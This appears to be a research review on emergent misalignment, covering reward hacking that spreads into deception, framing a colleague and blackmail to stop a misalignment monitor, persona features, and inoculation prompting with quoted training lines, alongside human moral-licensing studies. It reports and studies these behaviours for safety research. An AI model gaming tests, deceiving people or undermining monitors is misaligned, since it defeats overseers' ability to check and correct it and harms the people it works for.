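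In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models and public programming problems. They report that most of their models learned to cheat but that the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one test, the model works for a trading firm and learns that its programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, which gives it a reason to frame someone. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system to detect misaligned behaviour. The table gives the share of misaligned responses in some of the runs that learned to cheat.

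| Model and source of its knowledge of the cheats | General questions | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents (two runs) | 2.5% and 3.5% | 65% and 39% | 4% and 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents (two runs) | 2.1% and 2.7% | 25% and 15% | 9% and 15% |

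Cheating may not have caused all of the misalignment. Two of the four models became more misaligned from reading the documents, before they had been rewarded for anything. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when it went through the same training with the loopholes closed. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, hardly changed when its prompt described the cheats, and became less misaligned when it had both the prompt and the documents.

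Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. The model's misalignment rose at about the same time as it learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to, although the training was otherwise the same.

Supervised examples can have a similar effect. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found in *School of Reward Hacks* that a model could become misaligned after fine-tuning on demonstrations of cheating, even when the tasks were harmless.

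Other experiments found a narrower effect. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to cheat only through reinforcement learning sometimes found new cheats in new environments, but did not become broadly misaligned. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their test for general malice, but it more often deceived people and undermined oversight. In the arithmetic puzzles used by Khalifa and colleagues, cheating learned through reinforcement learning also spread beyond the original kind of task.

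Learning to cheat therefore seems to spread to other cheating and deception more readily than to general malice. The British results fit this, since models that gave misaligned answers to only 2% or 3% of general questions could be far more willing to frame a colleague. A developer who checks only for malicious statements could easily miss this dishonesty.

### Inferring a character from a cheat

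One explanation for the spread is that training shifts a model's character, or persona, meaning the set of traits it displays together. A model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of human writing, and information about what sort of person is writing improves those predictions. If the model is then trained on answers that a dishonest person would be more likely to give, it may start to behave more like a dishonest person in general.

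Suppose that there are only two possible characters, with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the honest one. The honest character cheats on 2% of tasks and the dishonest one on 50%. A cheat is then 25 times as likely to come from the dishonest character, so observing one multiplies the odds by 25:

new odds of dishonesty = old odds × (0.5 ÷ 0.02)

| Cheats observed | Odds, dishonest to honest | Probability of the dishonest character | Chance of cheating on the next task |
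|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 25 to 99 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 | 625 to 99 | 86% | 43% |
| 3 | 15,625 to 99 | 99% | 50% |

The last column combines the two characters' cheating rates, weighted by each character's probability. This combined rate applies to any task, so cheating a few times on code would also raise the chance that the model lies about a used car.

The calculation describes what training may favour, and nobody has found a network that performs it. Training makes the text in the examples more probable. If the easiest way to do that is to strengthen a dishonest character the model already has, then everything else that character would say also becomes more probable.

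The same calculation explains Betley's teaching control. An honest assistant is quite likely to write insecure code for a teacher who requests it. If the honest and dishonest characters would each do so half the time, the odds of the dishonest character are multiplied by 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and its probability stays at 1%.

It may also explain Nadaf's finding that a fixed amount of bad advice caused more misalignment when it covered four subjects instead of one. The increase was greater than the separate effects would account for. Someone who gives bad advice on everything is more likely to be a bad adviser in general than someone who gives bad advice only on medicine, who may just be ignorant of the subject.

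However, two general characters are not enough to explain what happens when good and bad examples are mixed. Honest acts are evidence too, and in the example each one multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 0.5 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.51, so training data with less than about 17% cheating would favour the honest character. Wang and colleagues' results for health advice roughly fit this prediction, as misalignment appeared only when a quarter of the answers were wrong. For code, the share was three-quarters. The drop in Qwen's honesty when 1% of the advice was wrong does not fit the prediction at all.

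Models may instead learn different characters for different situations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when told to write its answer as Python text. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. That model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

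If the evidence counts separately in each context, a small share of bad examples can be enough, because nearly all the examples that resemble code or fish are bad. This also means a good average score on standard questions is weak evidence that the training did no harm.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have looked for such characters in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into simpler patterns called features. Of 2.1 million features, they identified 1,000 that had become more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. They then strengthened or weakened each one and kept the ten that most influenced misalignment.

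The most influential of the ten features responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's answers did not yet show any misalignment. Several of the other nine features are related to sarcasm.

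In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening one of these features could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text associated with the features and found many stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the model learned the character from ordinary human writing, before the fine-tuning.

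Chen and colleagues (2025) used a related method. They compared a model's activations when it was told to be evil with its activations when it was told to be kind, and called the difference a persona vector. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along such vectors. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that when different datasets made models misaligned, the models' activations shifted in very similar directions.

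These experiments show that strengthening a feature or direction can produce misalignment, but fine-tuning could still produce it in another way. Nadaf tested this by fine-tuning Qwen while removing the part of its activations associated with reckless characters. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and removing a random part of the same size made no difference. This is the strongest evidence that the character matters during training. But the experiment covers only one model, and that model also failed to learn the bad advice in the examples, so the result does not show that it could have learned to give that advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

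*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that all misalignment comes from one evil character with one location inside the model. The researchers measured how similar the directions of misalignment were in models trained on different data, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.28%. If all misalignment came from one character in one location, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers.

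Li and colleagues also found that a model gave more misaligned answers to questions that resembled its training data. They measured the resemblance in the model's activations before any fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. When they instead instructed models to play an evil character, the average correlation was close to zero (−0.08), though it varied widely between models. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

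These findings are compatible with the model having several characters that different contexts bring out, but they are evidence against a single evil character taking over the whole model. Wang and colleagues had already found that different kinds of bad advice activate different mixtures of features.

### Whether a broad change is simply easier to learn

Misconduct may spread beyond the training topic even if the model has no character. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that training reaches a general solution more efficiently than a narrow one, and that the general solution is more stable. "Give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", and training only on medical questions doesn't require the model to learn the exception.

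Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the training steps. None of the schedules produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. We would expect this result if broad solutions are easier to reach, but methods other than changing the schedule might still find a narrow one.

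Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, as the character account predicts. However, the highest-rated answers also caused some misalignment, which the account does not explain, because good chemistry answers are not evidence of bad character. Fine-tuning on almost any new material may weaken some of a model's earlier safety training.

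Nadaf's measurements suggest that these general effects are large. The first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable, as did the first step on a version of the same code presented as teaching material. The difference between the two was only about 7% of their shared effect. A step on harmless conversation raised the probability slightly more than the insecure code did. The implied intention therefore had a small but measurable effect on that model.

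The two explanations are compatible, because the model's existing character could make the broad change easier. They differ most in how well they explain the teaching control. If a broad rule were simply easier to learn, it is unclear why including a reason in the user's request should stop training on the same insecure code from causing wider misconduct. Betley's original result therefore favours the character account, but Nadaf did not reproduce the difference in Qwen's answers, which weakens that support.

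### How little corrective data restores a model

Emergent misalignment is surprisingly easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and retrained it on secure ones. After 35 small training steps, with fewer than 150 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned after the same number of steps. The health advice had mostly repaired the model's general behaviour, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure programs.

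The two-character calculation does not predict this quick recovery. In that calculation, it takes about five honest acts to cancel one cheat, so 6,000 insecure programs would require almost 30,000 secure ones. But the effects of training examples evidently do not simply add up. Each example has less effect as similar ones are repeated, so the last few thousand insecure programs probably added little. Secure programs had become less predictable to the model, so each one would have had a strong effect at first.

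But a model that passes the usual tests may still be partly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. It then behaved well on ordinary questions, but when it had to write its answers as Python text, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. Even 0.41% is low, and the extra training had clearly helped. Anthropic's team reported the same kind of gap after further training on conversations. To check whether such training has worked, a developer needs to test the model on prompts that resemble the data that made it misaligned.

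### Comparison with people

The character account resembles self-perception theory, in which people infer what they are like from what they do. Self-concept maintenance theory instead predicts that a small, excusable cheat will not spread. If models worked this way, training on subtle errors should cause less misalignment than training on blatant ones. But Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice, and Hu's results varied by subject. Where misconduct did not spread, as with the fish recipes, features of the prompt, rather than an excuse, contained it.

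The resemblance to self-perception is also limited. Bem's theory is about what people infer from their own acts, but in fine-tuning the model learns from text that somebody else wrote. Reinforcement learning is closer to Bem's theory because the model produces the cheating answers itself. Its training rule, however, makes rewarded answers more probable whether or not anything in the model represents them as its own. People also do not reliably follow one bad act with another, so evidence about people would not have led us to expect emergent misalignment.

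Bem's theory gives most weight to freely chosen acts, and researchers have tested whether choice also makes a difference in a model. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, then to rate him as a leader using its broad knowledge and ignoring the essay. In a first study of 150 conversations, its ratings were still about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay, and about one lower after a hostile essay, than after an essay on an unrelated subject.

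The second study had 900 conversations. In some, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write one kind of essay. In others, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. This second instruction is a standard technique in experiments on people.

| Essay | Change in rating when ordered | Change in rating when "free to choose" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
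| Hostile to Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The changes are measured in standard deviations, relative to writing an unrelated essay under the same instructions. Apparent choice made the effect about a third larger in both directions. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and found that differences in quality did not explain the larger effect. They concluded that GPT-4o behaves as if it had something like a human sense of self, but did not claim that it is conscious.

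In a published criticism, Cummins and colleagues attributed the results to "context window effects". The essay was still in the model's context when it gave its rating, and models tend to produce text consistent with what came before. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues denied that they had treated the model as human and presented new data that they said invalidated the criticism.

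The context clearly accounts for much of the result, since GPT-4o changed its ratings substantially even when it had no choice, a situation in which people usually change their attitudes little. The ratings changed more when the model had a choice, and continuing the essay's tone does not obviously explain that difference. But the instructions offering a choice were also worded differently, which could have affected the ratings in some other way. The study also tested opinions rather than dishonesty, and it changed only the model's context, not its weights, so it can't show that training works by self-perception.

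A better test would use the same essay and the same offer of a choice in two conversations, presenting them as the model's own in one and as a different writer's in the other. If the model changed its rating equally in both, it would be responding to the text and not to having written it. Repeating the comparison with an act of cheating instead of an essay, then giving the model an unrelated chance to lie, would show whether it treats its own dishonesty differently from anyone else's.

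## How permission during training limits the spread of dishonesty

Betley's team found little broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code when the user in each example had asked for insecure code. Inoculation prompting uses the same idea. Developers can't always remove every bad example from their data or fix every flaw in their graders, so they add a line to the training prompts that requests or permits the misconduct, then leave that line out when people use the model.

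### Adding a request and then removing it

Two teams published tests of this idea in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on coding problems paired with solutions that cheated. One problem was to write a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of any number. Its only test used the input 10, for which the correct answer is 2, and the example solution passed by returning 2 for every number.

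Wichers and colleagues left that solution unchanged but added a sentence to the prompt, telling the model to write code that worked only on the given test and failed on all other inputs. After training, they removed the sentence and gave the model new problems. It solved more problems and cheated on fewer than a model trained without the sentence. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also solved more problems than it had before training, although every solution in its training data was a cheat. The researchers think that it still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from those solutions.

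The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes a model most when the training text is improbable. If the prompt asks for a cheat, a cheating answer is less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula:

change in cheating without the line = k × (cheating rate in the examples − cheating rate that the line produces before training)

k is the share of the training effect that carries over to prompts without the line. Suppose every training example shows cheating and k is 0.5. If the line makes the untrained model cheat 20% of the time, training raises cheating on prompts without the line by 40 percentage points. If the line makes it cheat 90% of the time, the rise is only 5 points.

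The formula implies that developers can choose a line by testing how much misconduct it produces before training. In four of five cases, the correlation between this early misconduct and the line's later success was between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2. None of the added lines made it cheat before training, but they still worked, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* that the method can suppress one trait and leave another. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters, with the added line "You always speak in Spanish." After training, the model answered new questions without that line in English, but still often in capitals.

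Tan and colleagues then tried to prevent emergent misalignment. One of their datasets contained insecure code, another contained demonstrations of cheating, and a third contained harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on each made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned, but adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the effect. But the models trained on insecure code with this line still wrote insecure code when tested without it. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the line described general malice and not the coding habit.

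### How much the wording matters

Small changes in wording can decide whether the method works.

| Unwanted behaviour | Wording that worked | Wording that failed or worked much less well |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from insecure code | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | "You are evil." |
| Misalignment from insecure code | "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort" | "users often ask you to write code" |
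| Agreeing with users' wrong answers in maths | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | "Respond as if the above solution is correct." |
| Abusive replies on a forum | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | "Write a response to this post which will trigger a moderation API" |

The first two rows come from Tan and colleagues and the last two from Wichers and colleagues. The second row suggests that the line has to describe the misconduct, since the two versions are otherwise almost the same. Tan and colleagues found further support for this when they taught a model to speak German whenever its prompt said "You are Alice". Including that sentence during further training on German answers then kept the German from spreading. The sentence had no such effect on a model that had not learned the association.

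But the line's meaning doesn't fully explain its effect. Tan and colleagues also studied how a model can come to love owls after training on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model. Telling the model during training that it hated owls prevented this, while telling it that it loved birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than what the sentence said about owls.

The method also depends on the model being able to follow the line and not refusing to. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that the method failed to suppress hate speech in a model whose safety training made it refuse the request.

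The success with maths answers is also in doubt. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim on a version of the task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts. This is a serious gap for honesty, because a model can stop endorsing a falsehood without telling the user the truth.

### Permission in reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic tested the method in reinforcement learning on the company's real coding tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a prompt that allowed cheating reduced broad misalignment by 75% to 90%. If a model misbehaved in 20% of tests after ordinary training, that reduction would lower the rate to between 2% and 5%. The models still learned to exploit the coding tasks. Anthropic has said it now uses the method to train Claude.

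Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with their Llama model, using wordings from Anthropic's experiment. In one, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models learned to cheat, but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

The British team, Golechha and colleagues, did not find this benefit when they trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, including one that forbade cheating and one that requested it. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when the prompt encouraged it. It framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often in the runs with inoculation prompts. The training also penalized the model for moving away from its original version. Later runs suggested that misalignment would have been somewhat higher without this penalty,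 so the prompts may have had little to prevent, but permission evidently does not protect every model.

### The character calculation with permission

The two-character calculation shows how a model can go on cheating without becoming much more dishonest in general. Without permission, a cheat was 25 times as likely to come from the dishonest character as from the honest one. Now suppose that the prompt permits cheating, so the honest character cheats half of the time and the dishonest one 60% of the time:

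new odds of dishonesty = old odds × (0.6 ÷ 0.5)

| Cheats observed | Probability of the dishonest character, no permission | Probability of the dishonest character, with permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 86% | 1.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.9% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 28% |

After two permitted cheats, the model would still cheat about half the time when the prompt allowed it. On a task without permission, it would cheat 2.7% of the time, compared with 43% if the same two cheats had not been permitted.

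The last rows show that permission can fail if there are enough permitted cheats, because each is still slight evidence of dishonesty unless permission makes cheating equally likely under both characters. In preliminary experiments, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation might work less well with longer training, but they suspect a different cause, that long training changes how the model interprets the added line.

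Jose and Stastny tried giving the permission in advance, and their result is harder for this account to explain. They trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. If it really regarded cheating as compatible with good character, learning to cheat should not have made it misaligned. But it became more misaligned than models with no inoculation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

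The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on one test before it learned to cheat, but the result held when the researchers excluded that test. The researchers suggest that such documents can teach a model a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect it.

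Part of the benefit may not depend on permission. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed line can keep a trait from spreading to prompts without that line, because the model learns to show the trait when it sees those words. This could explain a result from Khalifa and colleagues, who used an added line to say only that the test would pass if the model made no errors. Two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the line and hardly ever without it.

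In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, did much worse than requests to cheat, so adding an arbitrary line can't explain all of the benefit. But an experiment that compares an inoculation prompt only with no added line will overstate the effect of permission.

### Comparison with human excuses

Cheating with permission is like a clerk falsifying a record on a manager's orders, in that neither act is much evidence of a dishonest character. Excuses can also separate an act from a person's character, but people usually make up their own, sometimes perhaps only after the act. In training, the developer gives permission before the model answers.

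In people, a good excuse seems to increase cheating. For example, participants claimed to have solved more matrices when they were paid in tokens than when they were paid in cash. Permission to cheat can also make a model cheat more while the permission is in force. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo learned to cheat sooner when it was encouraged to. The developer accepts this in the hope that the model will misbehave less elsewhere. Someone who pads an expense claim and calls it "rounding up" has no such aim, and can use the same excuse next month.

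Inoculation differs from human excuses in other ways too. Human excuses are thought to work by reducing self-reproach, while inoculation needs only a prompt that makes the training answer less surprising. Mazar, Amir and Ariely expected excuses to become less convincing as cheating grew, but for a model, a stronger request often works better. Asking for "very mean" replies reduced abuse more than asking for harassing ones. A person who believes that everyone cheats can use that belief as an excuse in almost any situation, but a similar general belief did not protect Jose and Stastny's model.

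### When the behaviour comes back

The model keeps what it learned with the line even after the line is removed. Dubiński and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 wrong answers to trivia questions, with a line saying that it answered trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. When they restored the line and asked about other subjects, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned. The line called for truthful answers to those questions, so the model was not just obeying it.

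That figure comes from training on wrong answers written by another model. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the figure was 11.6%, and similar or opposite lines no longer caused any misalignment. Including the reasoning behind another model's answers in the training text also helped, reducing DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's models also learned from their own answers and reasoned before giving them, which may be one reason the method worked well there. However, Anthropic tested its models without the added line, so the reduction of 75% to 90% does not show how they behave when a user's prompt resembles that line.

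The cues that bring a trait back can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal details that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the training data. They then trained ten models with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the line, seven gave that name in at most 1% of answers. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%.

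"Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back, although it means the opposite. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, was safer because only lines very close to it brought the name back.

Some misconduct also appears when no line is added to the prompt. The inoculated models in the Hitler experiment still gave misaligned answers to 6% of general questions, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. These averages leave out one of the ten models, in which inoculation had failed to suppress the Hitler character.

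There may be a trade-off between preventing the spread of misconduct and avoiding such triggers. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small study by Joseph Bejjani in which the lines that best prevented misalignment also brought it back most reliably. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a variant that marks unsafe training with an invented word. Every prompt containing the word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated it often did too.

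Several teams are trying to make the triggers narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the request to only some training examples and pairs clean examples with neutral, unrelated or negated lines. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training in which the model sees the line from its earlier training but learns to answer as it would without it.

Riché and colleagues replace the line with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that already produces the bad behaviour. They attach it during training and remove it before release. In their tests, the simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than a prompt did, and it also worked on hate speech. But it preserved less of what they wanted the model to learn, and the results varied too much between tasks to show how large the overall improvement was.

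### Whether models learn to look for permission

A model trained to cheat with permission might become more willing to cheat whenever someone asks. Wichers and colleagues tested this by asking the trained models to misbehave. Inoculation increased compliance in two of six models. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B, also became more likely to follow harmful instructions in general, but the other models tested for this did not. Tan and colleagues also found that inoculated models gave harmful answers slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant.

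A model that looks for permission does more than comply with a request, and nobody appears to have tested for this behavior directly. A researcher could give a model a coding task with a loophole and a folder of project notes that it does not need to read. If inoculation teaches a model to look for permission, an inoculated model should open the notes more often than one that learned to cheat without permission. It should also cheat more when the notes contain a vague remark such as "just get the tests to pass".

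The risk matters most if developers use inoculation to deal with cheating itself. Kohonen argues in *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* that they should not, because the method is better suited to stopping a trait from spreading than to stopping reward hacking. An alternative by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues collects a model's answers to prompts that discourage misconduct, then trains the model as if the prompts had permitted misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues explain that this teaches a model to resist misconduct even when its instructions allow it.

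## Whether good conduct leads to later dishonesty

Research on moral licensing suggests that people who have done something good can feel freer to misbehave afterward. For example, someone who gave to charity in the morning might feel free to pad an expense claim in the afternoon. If models behaved this way, training them to be honest on some tasks could make them less honest on others.

### Credits and credentials

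Benoît Monin and Dale Miller popularized the idea in 2001. They gave some participants a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements, then asked everyone whether a hypothetical job would suit a White person better than a Black person, or a man better than a woman. The job description made the workplace seem hostile to Black people or women, so participants could explain a discriminatory answer as concern for the applicant. People who had rejected the prejudiced statements were more likely to give a discriminatory answer.

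Psychologists have two main explanations for how a good deed could lead to a bad one. In the credits explanation, a good deed works like a bank deposit. It raises people's opinion of themselves above the level they need to feel comfortable, so they can then do something bad without falling below it. In the credentials explanation, a good deed changes how people interpret the later act. Someone who has just rejected a sexist statement and then favors a man over a woman can tell themselves that they must have had a fair reason.

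Credits should offset many kinds of misdeed, so a gift to charity could offset a false claim on the matrix task. Credentials should help only if the later act is ambiguous and resembles the good deed, so the same gift shouldn't work as a credential, because it doesn't make a false claim about matrices look more honest. In the self-concept maintenance formula, credits would raise k, the amount of cheating a person can explain away, on both similar and unrelated tasks.

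### How the estimates shrank

Researchers usually report the size of the effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the standard deviation on the matrix task were 4 matrices, a d of 0.87 would mean about 3.5 extra matrices and a d of 0.15 would mean 0.6.

Those two values come from the original experiments and their largest replication. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) give Monin and Miller's effect as 0.87 in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated published experiments, found an effect of 0.15 with more than 3,000 people.

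*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 published and unpublished studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the moral licensing effect at d = 0.31. The effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which is a sign of publication bias.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this, using a later and larger collection of studies. One of their methods relies on the fact that a small study has a large error, so it reaches significance only if it finds a large effect. If the other small studies stay unpublished, the published ones will show larger effects than big studies do. The method fits a line to this relationship:

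effect found = corrected effect + slope × standard error

Suppose the line gives an effect of 0.5 at a standard error of 0.3, and 0.2 at a standard error of 0.1. The slope is then 1.5, and the estimated effect for a study so large that its standard error is zero is 0.05.

On the real data, this method gave a corrected d of −0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. A second method estimates how likely researchers are to publish a nonsignificant result and adjusts the average accordingly. It gave a d of 0.18, which was significant. Kuper and Bott suspect that the first figure may be too low and the second too high, so the true average could be small or zero.

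One of the failed replications concerned cheating itself. In 2010, Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong reported that people who had been able to buy environmentally friendly products then shared less money and stole more. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová later found no such effect in studies with 1,274 people.

A meta-analysis can only combine existing results, including the bad ones. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, instead chose studies at random from the literature and reran them with preregistered plans and samples 2.5 times as large. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed the opposite (people who had done something good behaved better afterwards) and 72% showed no effect.

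The 8% is two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. The clearer one was about dishonesty, with people declaring less taxable income after earning it on a platform with a social purpose. But if good deeds had no effect, 25 independent tests would still produce at least one significant licensing result about 47% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the five results in the opposite direction, since it would produce fewer than one on average. All of the replications took place online, so they could not include studies that need people to meet in person.

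### Whether anybody is watching

The online setting may matter because people could use good deeds to manage their reputation. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) predicted in advance that licensing would be stronger when other people were watching. Their meta-analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, covered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants.

| Participants were | Average effect (g) | After correction for publication bias |
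|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Unobserved | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The measure g is d with a small adjustment for sample size. After correction, the data from observed participants were about nine times as likely with a licensing effect as without one. The ratio was also about nine for unobserved participants, but in favor of no effect.

If this is right, people use a good record mainly to protect themselves from other people's judgement, much as some liars avoid reporting the highest die roll to look honest. We would then expect little licensing in the matrix and dice tasks, where participants believe nobody can see them cheat. However, Rotella and colleagues regard the evidence on private motives as inconclusive. They also compared different experiments, and those with observers may have differed from the others in other ways.

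Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference in effects between studies in which the same people apparently observed both the good deed and the later act and studies that presented the two acts to separate audiences. If reputation explained the effect, it should be larger with a shared audience, because a good reputation should help most with people who know about the good deed.

### What people do after good and bad acts

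Ferguson and colleagues conducted the broadest review of how one moral act affects the next. Unlike earlier meta-analyses of licensing, theirs included studies regardless of what the researchers had predicted. Each study randomly assigned some people to perform, recall or imagine a good or bad act, then compared their next act with that of a control group.

Besides licensing, the review covers moral compensation, in which people behave better because they have behaved badly, and negative consistency, in which they behave badly again. Positive consistency means continuing to behave well after behaving well before.

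| First act | What people could do next | Number of effects | Average effect (g) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Something bad | 67 | 0.25 | Licensing |
| Good | Agree to a larger request for help | 37 | 0.44 | Positive consistency |
| Good | Something else good | 109 | 0.03 | None |
| Bad | Something good | 113 | 0.27 | Compensation |
| Bad | Something bad | 18 | −0.02 | None |

The second row comes from research on the "foot in the door", in which people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a bigger one. Across all the studies that began with a good act, the average effect was close to zero (0.04) because licensing and consistency largely cancelled each other out.

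The licensing figure is the most relevant to dishonesty because the bad acts included cheating, but two corrections for missing studies reduced it to −0.04 and 0.004. The same corrections reduced the compensation figure to −0.01 and 0.12. Ferguson and colleagues treat their uncorrected figures as upper estimates. The median licensing study had 80 participants, which would give it only about a 20% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25.

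Neither explanation of licensing predicted where it would appear. The modern version of the credits account predicts no licensing when the later act is an obvious wrong that contradicts the good deed, because people would look like hypocrites. But licensing appeared in those studies (0.25) and not in the studies where the account predicts it (−0.03). Where the credentials account predicts licensing, people who had done something good tended to behave better (by 0.16).

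These tests depend on the rough assumption that failing to do good is more ambiguous than doing something bad. When the reviewers instead judged the ambiguity of bad acts case by case, all three averages were close to zero. Neither method gave either account much support.

### Whether one bad act makes people worse

The review found no reliable negative consistency under any conditions. This weakens the claim that a single bad act makes people generally worse. Self-perception theory would predict that effect if people concluded from the act that they were dishonest. People who had done, recalled or imagined something wrong should then have behaved worse than the control group when they had another chance to do wrong. On average they did not, and they did more good than the control group when they had the opportunity.

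Carlsmith and Gross (1969) led participants to believe that they were giving another person painful electric shocks. Those participants were later more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign. If they had concluded that they were people who hurt others, they would have had less reason to volunteer.

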